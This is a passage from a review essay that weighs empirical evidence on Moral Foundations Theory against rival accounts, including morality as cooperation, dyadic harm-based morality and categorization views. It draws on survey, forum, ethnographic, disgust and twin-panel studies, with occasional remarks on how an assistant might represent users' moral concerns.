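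Landy and Bartels therefore ran a study with 367 people that measured how much learning of one wrong raised their estimate that the same person would commit another. If learning that a driver had jumped a queue raised someone's estimate that the driver would ignore an injured man from 30% to 65%, the rise was 35 points. With the propriety grouping, the average rise was 13.3 points for wrongs in the same group and 3.6 for wrongs in different groups. With the individualizing and binding groups, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. Both groupings helped predict which wrongs people linked, and the propriety grouping did somewhat better.

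The final study appears to support the new grouping much more strongly, but its result could simply reflect which violations people think are rare. Given two earlier wrongs, 96% of 372 people made estimates that fit the new grouping better than its rival, with a median correlation of 0.45. However, the new grouping predicted high estimates only for violations of care, fairness, authority or loyalty, while the rival predicted them only for violations of liberty or purity. People who merely thought liberty and purity violations were rare would have produced the same result. In the study that corrected for this, 62% of people leaned towards the new grouping, and the median correlation was only 0.04.

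This research also started from the foundations. Landy and Bartels picked acts that were clear examples of one foundation each, and their analysis could only merge or separate whole foundations. It could not have shown, for example, that family loyalty groups with respect for elders but patriotism does not. They acknowledge that they may have left out important virtues, especially honesty.

Landy and Bartels's participants were also predicting behaviour, which is different from saying what they value. Someone might expect a man who insults his boss to cheat as well, because he seems like a rule-breaker, and still consider cheating far worse. Landy and Bartels therefore don't think their results are a problem for Moral Foundations Theory as its supporters usually present it.

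### Moral events in daily life

In *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues studied events that participants reported from their own lives. They contacted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by smartphone five times a day for three days, and asked each time whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. Participants reported such an event in 28.9% of 13,240 replies and described it in their own words. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into eight categories.

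| Category | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Care | 50.6% |
| Fairness | 13.9% |
| Honesty | 12.8% |
| Authority | 5.6% |
| Purity | 5.2% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% |
| Self-discipline | 3.8% |
| Liberty | 3.3% |

Hofmann and colleagues built their coding scheme on the foundations and added honesty and self-discipline because some events did not fit. The five original foundations account for 80.1% of the events, which they take as confirmation of the theory's core. *Some good news about everyday moral life*, an essay by researchers at the website YourMorals.org, calls it "resounding support". The foundations are broad enough to hold most everyday events, and care alone holds half of them, but the 80% doesn't show that people's concerns divide along the same lines.

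Honesty is harder to fit into the theory. It accounted for more events than loyalty and authority combined. According to the YourMorals.org essay, the site's researchers had been discussing honesty, liberty and self-discipline as possible additions for over a year. When the theory's developers revised the list in 2023, they split fairness instead of adding any of these.

The political results fit the theory better. Conservatives more often described events involving loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals more often described fairness, liberty and honesty. Nobody had asked them to rate these concerns, so the pattern does not depend on the wording of the MFQ. But the association was weak, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

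Asking people about morality five times a day may also make them notice more of it. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* by analysing short recordings that a phone app made at intervals during the day. They found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 recordings from 542 Americans. In a separate survey, people guessed that morality came up in about 21.5% of their interactions.

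The coders again used the five foundations, along with a category for general words such as "right" and "wrong". Their examples show that the categories can include text that is not obviously a moral judgment, such as "I love you too sweet pea" under care and "Ew. That looks disgusting" under degradation, the opposite of purity. Sometimes the coders agreed that a snippet was moral but disagreed about which foundation it belonged to.

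### Dilemmas from an online forum

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict in their lives and strangers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues collected 369,161 of these stories and about 11 million comments.

The researchers wanted the categories to come from the stories, so three of them read about 400 posts, listed the types of dilemma they found, and revised the list using another 100. The final list had 29 types, including broken promises, rudeness and having feelings one perhaps shouldn't have. Then 1,227 people used the list to label 5,090 posts, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels to classify the rest. In tests, the model's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.58 for a single human rater.

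The most common type, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something that a friend, partner or relative disapproved of. Overreacting (35.7%), failing to do what someone in a relationship expected (24.0%) and unintended harm (22.9%) were also common. Readers judged dishonesty most harshly. On average, 45.3% of the weighted verdicts went against people who might have cheated and 43.2% against people who might have lied, compared with 39.2% for intentional harm. The forum attracts doubtful cases, so these figures do not show that people generally consider lying worse than violence.

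Yudkin and colleagues also counted words associated with each foundation. Their three fairness types correlated with fairness words at 0.20 to 0.29, but lying, betraying secrets and making demands in a relationship had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. They conclude that the foundations cannot explain all the variation in everyday moral experience. That may be right, but these correlations are weak evidence for it, because word counts are a crude measure and even the types that plainly match a foundation had low correlations.

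The number 29 also depends on the researchers' choices. They divided harm into intentional, unintended, allowed and risked harm, and separated doing something unwelcome from failing to do something expected. These distinctions concern how people act as much as what they care about. Raters chose "other" only 0.3% of the time, but a list this long and broad leaves little out. At least two raters agreed on a type for 88.2% of posts, but each rater chose nearly three types per post, which made their choices more likely to overlap by chance.

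To make the list easier to read, Yudkin and colleagues grouped the types under six themes: fairness, harm, honesty, relational obligation, social norms and feelings. They based these on earlier theories and their own reading. They did not use factor analysis because it relies on co-occurrence, so it would separate related types that seldom appear in the same story, such as revealing a secret and concealing the truth, which both concern honesty. The boundaries between themes are not sharp, and the paper's table lists stealing under social norms while its methods section counts theft as a fairness violation.

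None of the 29 types is about purity, perhaps because people post on the forum when they are unsure whether they did wrong. Someone who is certain that eating pork is forbidden has no reason to ask. In a follow-up survey of 510 people, representative of the US population, the relative frequencies of the types were similar to those on the forum, with a correlation of 0.73. But the survey also asked about times when people worried that they were in the wrong, and the coders used the same 29 types, so it could have missed purity too.

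Other sources would probably produce a different list of moral categories. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from traditional societies' lists of acts that bring divine punishment, which presumably contain more about purity and less about everyday matters such as sharing expenses.

### General values and actual behaviour

General moral values have predicted behaviour only weakly, which is a reason to doubt that scores on the foundations would be useful for predicting what people do. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) reviewed studies that compared general moral values with particular kinds of behaviour. The significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so values explained at most 4% to 9% of the variation in behaviour.

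These effects are small for predicting one person's actions. If scores and behaviour both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60% of people with above-average scores also behave in the relevant way more than average, compared with 50% by chance. The real figure may be lower, because journals tend to publish studies that find an effect.

Van den Berg and colleagues then ran three studies of their own, using the MFQ and a questionnaire based on morality as cooperation. They also asked people about everyday behaviour such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. Scores on both questionnaires predicted this behaviour poorly. Questions about values tailored to the situation predicted it somewhat better.

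People's values may fail to predict their behaviour because a person must first notice that a value applies, weigh it against other values, form an intention and act on it, and circumstances can interfere at each step. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to rush through a friend's permit. But if the friend and a stranger were drowning, the same civil servant would probably save the friend first, so a single score for fairness cannot predict both choices.

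This evidence suggests that an assistant would learn more from what its user has done in similar situations than from a score on any general moral scale. It doesn't show that the five foundations are the wrong categories, since a different set of general values had the same problem.

### Seven problems of cooperation

The rival questionnaire comes from the theory of morality as cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of living together. They use the theory of non-zero-sum games, which are interactions where both sides can gain, to identify these problems, and they predict that each kind of problem produces its own kind of morality.

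Family values come from kin selection. If a person carries a rare gene, a sibling has a one-in-two chance of carrying it too. A gene that makes people help siblings can therefore spread if half the benefit to the sibling exceeds the loss to the helper.

Group loyalty solves coordination problems. Two hunters who want to meet don't care which of two places they choose, as long as they choose the same one. Shared customs and signs of membership help people make the same choice.

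Reciprocity solves the problem of exchange. Suppose two people each get 3 points if they help each other and 1 if neither helps. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single meeting, refusing to help always earns more points. But suppose they meet three times, and one of them helps at first, then copies what the other did last time. A partner who never helps gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while one who always helps gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The advantage of helping grows with more meetings, though anyone who knows which meeting is the last can still gain by refusing to help then. Gratitude, revenge and making amends help to keep such exchanges going.

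The other four types come from disputes over resources. Suppose two equally strong rivals want food worth 4 points, and losing a fight costs 10. If they fight, each can expect (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. They do better if they find a peaceful way to settle who gets the food:

| Way to settle the dispute | Type of morality |
|---|---|
| One side displays strength or skill | Bravery |
| The other side defers | Respect |
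| They divide the food | Fairness |
| Whoever had it first keeps it | Property rights |

Curry and colleagues derive their list of moral domains from game theory, so they can say in advance what belongs on it. They predict that care and purity will not form separate domains. In their view, care lumps together different reasons for helping, and purity has no explained connection to cooperation. They also object that the five foundations include none for family, reciprocity, bravery or property.

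However, the games do not require exactly seven types. Bravery and respect are two sides of the same contest, so counting them as a single type would give six. Curry and colleagues also expect the list to grow as game theorists identify more forms of cooperation.

To test the theory, they examined ethnographic accounts of 60 societies. The accounts came from over 600 sources, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Wherever the accounts showed how people judged one of the seven behaviours, they judged it good. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region. Curry told the World Economic Forum that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The paper makes a weaker claim, that the seven are "plausible candidates for universal moral rules".

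The study tested whether some societies condemn helping relatives or returning favours, but not whether the list is complete, because the researchers looked only for seven behaviours they had already chosen. A society could have strict food taboos, for example, without affecting the result. Approval of all seven also doesn't show that they are separate kinds. The theory allows people to condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when bank robbers are loyal to one another. This exception is reasonable, but it makes a counterexample harder to establish.

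In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to 256 societies by using a computer to search ethnographic texts for words related to the seven types. They again found most of the types in most societies, with small differences by region and by how societies got their food. Their results agreed with the earlier hand-coding, which suggests that the two methods detected much the same things. But the word lists came from the same theory, so the search could not have found an eighth type.

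Like the MFQ, the questionnaire contains relevance ratings and judgments that researchers wrote for categories they had already chosen. They may therefore have written the structure into these questions too.

### Which concerns recur

The table compares four lists. A dash means that a list has no separate category for the concern, though researchers might have put particular cases in another category.

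| Concern | MFQ-2 | Phone reports | Forum themes | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equality, proportionality | Fairness | Fairness | Fairness, reciprocity |
| Ties to particular people or groups | Loyalty | Loyalty | Relational obligation | Family, group loyalty |
| Harm and care | Care | Care | Harm | – |
| Authority | Authority | Authority | – | Respect |
| Purity | Purity | Purity | – | – |
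| Honesty | – | Honesty | Honesty | – |
| Liberty | – | Liberty | – | – |
| Self-discipline | – | Self-discipline | – | – |
| Manners and other social norms | – | – | Social norms | – |
| Feelings | – | – | Feelings | – |
| Bravery | – | – | – | Bravery |
| Property | – | – | – | Property rights |

Fairness and obligations to particular people or groups appear on every list. This is fairly good evidence that both concerns are common, even though the lists are not independent, since the researchers knew one another's theories. But the lists differ in what the obligations cover. In the MFQ-2 they are mostly to one's country, while the forum's relational obligations include hanging up a housemate's wet laundry.

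Care is missing only from the cooperation list, which instead divides helping by who receives it. Researchers could test this division by checking whether people who feel strongly about helping a brother also feel strongly about helping a stranger they will never see again. If the two attitudes varied independently, a single category for care would be misleading.

The number of categories varies. Landy and Bartels arrived at three groups, the cooperation theory has seven types, the phone study used eight categories, and the forum study has 29 types under six themes. Different counts don't by themselves prove that morality has no natural kinds, since narrow categories can fit inside broad ones, as species fit inside families. But these moral categories cut across one another. Cheating, for example, is the opposite of fairness in Moral Foundations Theory, a kind of dishonesty in the forum study,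 and a failure of reciprocity in the cooperation theory.

Whether purity appears depends even more on the method. It accounts for about one in 20 phone reports, but the forum catalogue has no category for it, and the cooperation theory predicts that it will not form a separate domain. An assistant that took its categories from the forum would have no suitable category for a family's practice of avoiding pork on religious grounds.

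## Experiments on whether perceived harm underlies all moral judgment

Some lists of moral concerns include purity and others leave it out. Kurt Gray and his colleagues explain this by arguing that purity is not a separate concern. In their view, people condemn incest, flag burning and assault because they see each as hurting someone. If they are right, a single mechanism produces moral judgments, and the foundations are at most the topics of those judgments.

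### An agent and a victim

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people understand every wrong as a dyad, a pair of minds made up of an agent who acts on purpose and a patient who suffers. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, and treats perceived harm as a matter of degree. A man who beats a toddler fits this definition almost perfectly. If he trips over the toddler, he doesn't intend the damage, and if he beats a vending machine, nobody suffers. The theory therefore predicts that people will condemn beating the toddler most.

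The theory has two processes. In dyadic comparison, perceiving harm leads people to judge an act wrong. In dyadic completion, judging an act wrong leads people to perceive harm, so they see a victim even if there isn't an obvious one. Schein and Gray think the two processes reinforce each other. For example, a child whose parents call swearing wrong might start to notice people wincing at it, which would make swearing seem worse.

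Only comparison would make harm the basis of moral judgment. Completion would occur just as the theory predicts even if people condemned incest out of a concern for purity and imagined a victim only afterward.

### Victims of "harmless" wrongs

Haidt had earlier asked people about acts he designed to be harmless, such as sex between adult siblings who use contraception and keep it secret. Many people called this wrong but could not say why, a reaction known as moral dumbfounding. Haidt concluded that something other than harm caused their judgment.

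In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested whether people see supposedly harmless wrongs as harmless. In one of their five studies, people said whether various acts had victims, either under time pressure or after a delay. Those under time pressure reported more victims, whereas they should have reported fewer if people invent victims afterwards to justify their judgments. In the other studies, reading about these wrongs brought ideas of harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's blog, Schein and Gray add that liberals and conservatives both see harm in acts such as necrophilia and masturbation.

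These results weaken the argument from dumbfounding, because people may not believe that nobody in a story gets hurt, even when they are told so. But the results are mainly evidence for completion, which supporters of the foundations can accept. Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto accept it in a post on the SPSP blog, but deny that it explains all of morality.

### A template shared by liberals and conservatives

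Schein and Gray's *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (2015) reports seven experiments on political differences. In one, people rated the immorality of short descriptions of harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal and impure acts. Across the paper, liberals and conservatives differed significantly in only 12% of the analyses, and those differences were small. Harm was the moral concern that came to mind most readily.

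Schein and Gray conclude that both sides condemn what they see as harmful but see harm in different places. Supporters of gay marriage see suffering when a couple cannot marry. Some opponents believe that the marriage will send the couple to hell, a far worse harm. On this account, researchers who consider it harmless to break sexual taboos wrongly assume that everyone shares their view.

Haidt, Graham and Ditto object that the experiments were unlikely to find political differences. The samples had only 79 to 111 people, and everyone who did not call themselves liberal, including moderates, counted as conservative. With 100 people split evenly into two groups, a study would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations only about half the time. If half of the "conservatives" are moderates whose views lie midway between the two sides, the difference between the groups shrinks by a quarter.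 So the 12% figure is weak evidence that liberals and conservatives judge alike.

Haidt and his co-authors also point out that the theory doesn't explain why the two sides see harm in different places. Gray's group has since proposed that people disagree about who is vulnerable to harm, for instance in disputes over immigration or the environment. This is a reasonable start, but it raises the question of where people's assumptions about vulnerability come from.

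### Impure or just weird

Many psychologists had found that people judge harm and purity differently. Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, suspected that the choice of scenarios explained the difference. Experiments on harm typically used murder or assault, while experiments on purity used acts such as masturbating with a dead chicken. Gray and Keeney found that the standard purity scenarios were weirder and less severe than both the standard harm scenarios and the impure acts that ordinary people came up with.

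The examples below show why this matters.

| | Familiar | Weird |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Punching someone in a bar | Hitting a stranger with a frozen fish |
| Impurity | Paying for sex | Masturbating with a dead chicken |

An experiment that compares the punch with the chicken changes both the kind of violation (harm or impurity) and how unusual the act is. If people say that the man with the chicken has a worse character, the reason may be impurity, or just that few people would think of doing such a thing. To tell which, researchers also need to test an unusual harmful act and a common impure one. According to Schein and Gray, the differences in how people process harm and impurity disappeared when the scenarios were more natural.

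Gray and Keeney also found a correlation of 0.87 between harm and impurity, high enough for Schein and Gray to doubt that the two are distinct. But the correlation could reflect general disapproval, because someone who thinks an act is terrible may rate it highly on every unpleasant quality the researcher asks about.

Graham replied in a comment called *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*, and Gray answered that his group had disconfirmed Moral Foundations Theory "on its own terms", using its own definitions and scenarios. Haidt, Graham and Ditto object that Gray's group tested a caricature in which each foundation is a module that responds to only one kind of wrong. If that were the theory, anyone who found incest both impure and harmful would refute it. They describe a foundation as only an innate readiness to develop certain concerns, so one act can easily trigger two foundations.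 This correction is fair and matches what Haidt and Joseph wrote in 2007, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a strong overlap between harm and purity no longer counts against it.

Weirdness may also be part of purity itself. If people evolved to avoid strange foods and sexual practices because these could spread disease, then matching scenarios for weirdness removes part of what the experiment is meant to study. Matching for severity doesn't raise this problem, because purity violations need not be mild.

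### How far "harm" can stretch

Haidt and his co-authors mainly object that Gray and his co-authors state the harm hypothesis more strongly in some papers than in others. In 2012 Gray and his co-authors wrote that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". Schein and Gray's 2015 experiments tested the weaker claim that harm is central, meaning more common, important or accessible than other concerns. That claim could be true even if purity and loyalty are separate from harm. Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in the West, and admit that their earlier writing sometimes implied that all the foundations mattered equally. The phone study, in which care accounted for half of everyday moral events, fits the weaker claim.

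They also repeat the complaint that Gray's group uses the word "harm" too broadly. If impurity is harm to the soul and disrespect is harm to authority, any offence will count as harm. Koleva and Haidt had raised a similar objection in a 2012 commentary whose title begins *Let's Use Einstein's Safety Razor*, a reference to the advice that theories should be as simple as possible but no simpler. In other commentaries on the original proposal, Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) found dyadic completion valuable but wrote that the proposal did not yet capture the complexity of real moral judgments. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, doubted that such a simple account could explain several documented features of moral judgment.

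The charge that the definition of harm has been stretched is stronger in some cases than in others. A believer who expects a sinner to burn in hell expects someone to feel pain, so that case fits the original definition, which requires a suffering patient. A burnt flag and a stained soul that feels nothing do not fit it.

Whether perceived harm explains moral judgments of suicide depends on how harm is defined. Joshua Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Liane Young gave Americans obituaries of people who had killed themselves or been murdered. Ratings of harm predicted how wrong people thought the murders were, but did not significantly predict judgments of suicide. People condemned suicide more if they thought it had tainted the dead person's soul. Gray argued in response that harm did predict the judgments, and Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) defended their conclusion in *Purity matters more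 than harm in moral judgments of suicide*. If tainting a soul counts as harming it, however, the result is consistent with both views.

Gray and his colleagues have since made a similar complaint about purity. They reviewed 158 psychology papers and found nine different understandings of the concept. Researchers' examples of impurity included taking drugs, vandalizing a church and having a messy house. In their view, psychologists have mostly put under purity whatever is not obvious harm to another person, and a concept with so many meanings is almost impossible to refute. This is a serious problem for a proposed foundation. But it doesn't follow that everything grouped under purity is harm, and "harm" has become nearly as flexible in the dyadic theory.

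The political evidence depends on these definitions too. Schein and Gray point out that conservatives look more concerned with purity when the questions are about sex and blasphemy. Questions about organic food and vaccines might make liberals look more concerned.

### Whether purity judgments follow different rules

If harm and purity judgments share one mechanism, changing an act's intention, amount or victim should affect both similarly. Liane Young, who co-wrote the original dyadic proposal, has produced much of the evidence that these changes affect the two differently.

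Young and Saxe (2011) compared acts such as poisoning a relative and committing incest, and varied what the person committing the act knew. People judged accidental harm less wrong than accidental incest, but failed attempts to harm more wrong than failed attempts at incest. Intent mattered for both, but more for harm. This difference is hard to explain if all moral judgments use one template that includes an intentional agent.

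Amount also seems to matter more for judgments of harm than for judgments of impurity. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of harm were highly sensitive to how often an act occurred and how large it was, while their judgments of impure acts were relatively insensitive to both. If the family whose assistant has never ordered pork worries about the suffering of pigs, a trace of gelatin is a much smaller problem than a weekly roast, but if they consider pork impure, the trace may be almost as bad.

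People also explain harmful and impure acts differently. Chakroff and Young (2015), in *Harmful situations, impure people*, found that people were more likely to attribute impure acts to the person and harmful acts to the situation. For example, they might assume that a man who hit someone had been provoked, but that a man who slept with his sister did so because of his character. The acts' abnormality partly explained this difference, though their wrongness did not, so Gray and Keeney's point about weirdness applies to some extent.

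Finally, moral judgment depends on whom an act affects. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) compared acts that people do to themselves with acts they do to others. Giving oneself an obscene tattoo would belong to the first group, and giving one to a sleeping friend to the second. Perceived harm predicted moral judgment about equally well in both groups, but perceived impurity predicted it more strongly for acts people do to themselves. Across many violations of varying severity, purity judgments also depended more than harm judgments on what people did to themselves, so mild scenarios cannot be the whole explanation. Still, harm mattered even when nobody else was involved, as dyadic morality predicts.

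Together, these studies are fairly good evidence against the strong claim that all moral judgment works in the same way. They are weaker evidence for a purity foundation, because most of the experiments compare one broad group of acts with another, and incest, suicide and forbidden food might each differ from assault for a different reason.

### Disgust and bad character

Disgust long seemed to offer a more direct test. If people respond to harm with anger and to impurity with disgust, the two emotions could be evidence of two foundations. Some psychologists even thought that disgust alone could make a neutral act seem wrong.

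*Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* (Schein, Ritter and Gray, 2016) cites a meta-analysis that casts doubt on whether disgust itself leads people to condemn an act. It covers experiments in which researchers induced disgust with something unrelated to the act people were judging, such as a bad smell. After correction for unpublished studies, the effect on moral condemnation was too small to be statistically significant. Schein and colleagues argue that disgust goes with condemnation because disgusting acts also seem harmful. However, disgust at the act itself may still contribute to condemnation, since a smell in the room gives people no reason to object to an act such as incest.

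A dispute over genetically modified food has the same difficulty. Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported that most American opponents rejected it absolutely, whatever the consequences, and that opposition was associated with disgust. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No absolutism here*, reanalysed the data and found that perceived harm was the best predictor of opposition, even among the supposed absolutists. They said it explained 30 times as much variance as disgust did, a figure that Scott and colleagues reject. Even if that figure were correct, opponents might call the food risky because they already dislike it.

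Newer experiments suggest that moral disgust is often a reaction to someone's character. Dolan (2026) describes three experiments by Daqing Liu and Roger Giner-Sorolla in *Dark personality traits spark moral disgust even when nobody gets hurt*. In one, 191 British adults read about people who did things such as swearing in public or making a false insurance claim. When a bystander objected, the offender either enjoyed the bystander's distress, denied doing harm, showed regret or did not react. Participants reported their feelings using photographs of angry and disgusted faces and a rating grid, so that they could not treat "angry" and "disgusted" as synonyms.

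| Offender's reaction | Disgust, adjusted for anger (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Pleasure at others' distress | 4.20 |
| Denial of harm | 3.67 |
| No reaction | 3.53 |
| Regret | 3.11 |

Anger, adjusted for disgust, ranged only from 3.28 to 3.60, and the differences were not significant. Participants also judged the sadistic offenders' character to be much worse. The results fit the idea that bad character causes disgust, but the researchers did not manipulate character ratings separately, so they cannot be sure which came first.

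This counts against the view that anger and disgust are the same reaction. It gives little support to a separate purity foundation, since insurance fraud has nothing to do with sex, food or religion. A supporter of dyadic morality could also say that people who enjoy others' distress are likely to hurt someone later.

### Neither one kind nor five

Gray proposes one template and Haidt several foundations, but both assume that a short list can describe the structure of moral judgments. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley (2014), in *Are Moral Judgments Unified?*, doubt this. They consider six features that might unite all moral judgments: content, how the judgments feel, their force, their form, their function and the brain mechanisms behind them. They conclude that none does, and recommend that researchers study narrower, carefully defined groups of judgments.

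A result about trolley accidents might not apply to insults or broken promises, even though all three involve moral judgment. Similarly, people call remembering a birthday party, knowing the capital of Peru and knowing how to ride a bicycle "memory", but a finding about one need not hold for the others. Other psychologists suggest that morality consists of a great many overlapping rules, with no feature common to all of them or even to distinct groups of them.

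McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, reach a similar position from research on how people form categories. They compare the category "morally wrong" with "things to pack into a suitcase". Toothbrushes and spare clothes have little in common until someone plans a trip, and frequent travellers learn to recognize quickly what belongs. People likewise learn from many particular cases that certain acts are wrong. They may later group hitting and kicking under "causing harm to people", so harm can be a learned generalization rather than the starting point of moral judgment.

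On this account, the features of an act that matter depend on context. People are quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about one being used when a boat sank than after reading about a well-worn one. Similarly, a lie might bring loyalty to mind when it protects a friend and fairness when it wins a job. McHugh and colleagues also have an explanation for dumbfounding that doesn't assume a hidden victim or a purity module. People learn that incest is wrong without ever discussing why, so they haven't practiced giving reasons.

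McHugh and colleagues criticize dyadic morality as a search for an essence that all moral wrongs share. This is partly unfair, because Schein and Gray describe a prototype that acts resemble to different degrees, not a sharp definition. But they do claim that resemblance to harm makes acts seem immoral, and this resemblance is a feature the acts share. The weakness of McHugh and colleagues' own categorization account is that it assumes judgments depend on context, so it is compatible with almost any pattern of judgments.

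### Results that would separate the positions

More ratings of the same kind will not settle the matter. Suppose that people's ratings of an act's harm, impurity and wrongness are all noisy measures of a single impression, and that each pair of ratings correlates at r = 0.87. A regression that predicts wrongness from the other two would give each of them a standardized weight of

r / (1 + r) = 0.87 / 1.87 ≈ 0.47

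If a single impression lay behind both harm and impurity, impurity would still appear to contribute as much as harm in the regression. The regression also could not show whether that impression was perceived harm or general disapproval. To find out, researchers have to change one thing and see how the judgments change.

| Experiment | One harm template | Separate foundations | No short list of kinds |
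|---|---|---|---|
| Convince people that nobody will suffer from an act | Condemnation falls sharply for every kind of wrong | It falls much more for harm than for purity | The drop varies widely, even among purity violations |
| Vary intent and amount in acts of equal weirdness and severity | Similar effects on all judgments | Effects differ between foundations but are similar within each | Effects differ about as much within foundations as between them |

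For either experiment to be decisive, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as harm. They could count an act as harmful only if the participant expects it to cause pain or distress to some being, such as a person, an animal, a soul in hell or God. If people still condemned acts that they did not expect to hurt anyone in this sense, the strong harm hypothesis would be false. To support purity as a foundation, researchers would also need to find that the experimental changes affect judgments of acts involving sex, food and religion in similar ways, and affect judgments of other wrongs differently.

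## Twin, panel and brain-imaging studies

Judgments of harm and purity may follow partly different rules without coming from separate innate mechanisms. If each foundation is such a mechanism, there should also be evidence for it beyond one set of answers. How much a person relies on each foundation should stay fairly stable over the years. Genes should explain some of the differences between people, and some of that genetic influence should be specific to each foundation. Foundations should shape people's politics more than politics shapes their foundations. Judgments about each foundation should also involve some distinct brain activity.

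### The dispute over innate modules

In *Can innate, modular "foundations" explain morality?* (2011), Christopher Suhler and the philosopher Patricia Churchland found some general elements of the theory plausible but thought its central terms, "innate" and "module", were too ambiguous to test. They also called the number of foundations contrived and argued that modules fit poorly with what neuroscientists know about how brains develop and work.

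Haidt and Joseph replied the same year in *How moral foundations theory succeeded in building on sand*. As the title suggests, they thought psychologists could build a useful theory before neuroscientists had worked out the underlying mechanisms. This has good precedents, such as Gregor Mendel's work on pea plants, which led him to infer units of heredity long before anyone knew what DNA did. But Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios, such as three purple-flowered plants to one white, so different results would have counted against it. Moral Foundations Theory makes much looser predictions, so it depends more on direct evidence of mechanisms.

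### Unstable concerns or a poor measure

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) surveyed Australian twins twice, about two years apart. People's foundation scores changed substantially between the surveys, but these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. The researchers also found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

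Haidt reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal in 2014 and later published his review. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, he praises the design but objects to the first survey, which had only two questions per foundation. All ten were relevance ratings, and three had performed too badly to be included in the final MFQ. Political ideology, by contrast, was measured with 23 items. To see how much this mattered, Haidt went back to data from 28,596 people who had taken a 40-item forerunner of the MFQ. The table shows the correlations without their signs.

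| Version | Questions per foundation | Average alpha | Average correlation with ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MFQ | 6 | 0.739 | 0.445 |
| Short MFQ | 4 | 0.706 | 0.401 |
| First twin survey | 2 | 0.532 | 0.286 |

Low reliability makes stable concerns look unstable. If the errors in the two surveys are unrelated, then

observed stability = true stability × √(reliability in survey 1 × reliability in survey 2)

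The second survey used the short MFQ. If alpha is taken as a rough estimate of reliability, scores from the two surveys would correlate at only √(0.532 × 0.706), or about 0.61, for people whose moral concerns had not changed. A measure of ideology with a reliability of 0.90 in both surveys would correlate at 0.90. The raw correlations would therefore make ideology look much more stable than moral concerns even if neither had changed.

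Haidt's figures also help separate the effect of asking few questions from that of asking bad ones. Cutting a scale from six average questions to two should lower an alpha of 0.739 to about 0.49, so the ten questions did no worse on alpha than expected for their number. But their correlation with ideology fell to 0.286, when the lower reliability should have reduced it only to about 0.38. Haidt thinks relevance ratings are too abstract to capture moral intuitions well. Another possibility is that the judgment questions are closer to politics, which would make their higher correlation with ideology not entirely an advantage.

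Smith and colleagues had defended their two-question scores by showing that these correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from the short MFQ. Haidt replied that a score will correlate with any longer score that contains it. He filled four columns with random digits, and the average of two columns correlated at 0.744 with the average of all four. The expected figure is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If four questions are as closely related as those in the short MFQ, the average of two should correlate with the average of all four at about 0.88. By this standard, the 0.88 for the best pair of questions was about as high as could be expected, but the 0.73 for the worst pair was hardly better than the result for random digits.

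Haidt concludes that we can learn nothing about stability from these data. That is a little too strong, because researchers can correct for unreliability if they can estimate it. But the correction here would be large and uncertain.

Rehren (2020), in a master's thesis at Duke University, found that judgments on the MFQ's items were about as stable as judgments on moral dilemmas and on the questionnaire from the cooperation theory. Judgments on the MFQ's items are therefore not unusually changeable, but this result gives no reason to think that the foundations are more deeply rooted than other moral views.

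People's moral concerns can be stable in strength or in how they rank against those of others the same age. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, gave the MFQ-2 to 835 Americans and 1,659 people in Britain. Scores for proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity rose with age, and the oldest participants scored about 0.75 standard deviations above the youngest. If this comes from ageing and not from differences between generations, people's concerns change over a lifetime. But if everyone's scores rose at the same pace, the 20-year-olds who scored highest on loyalty would still rank highest among their peers at 70, and the foundations would count as stable traits.

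### Whether politics comes first

Hatemi and Smith returned to the question with better data in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), written with Crabtree. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals*, the samples were more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited online.

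A panel study asks the same people the same questions at different times. Researchers can then predict each later score from both earlier ones:

later foundation = a × earlier foundation + b × earlier ideology

later ideology = c × earlier ideology + d × earlier foundation

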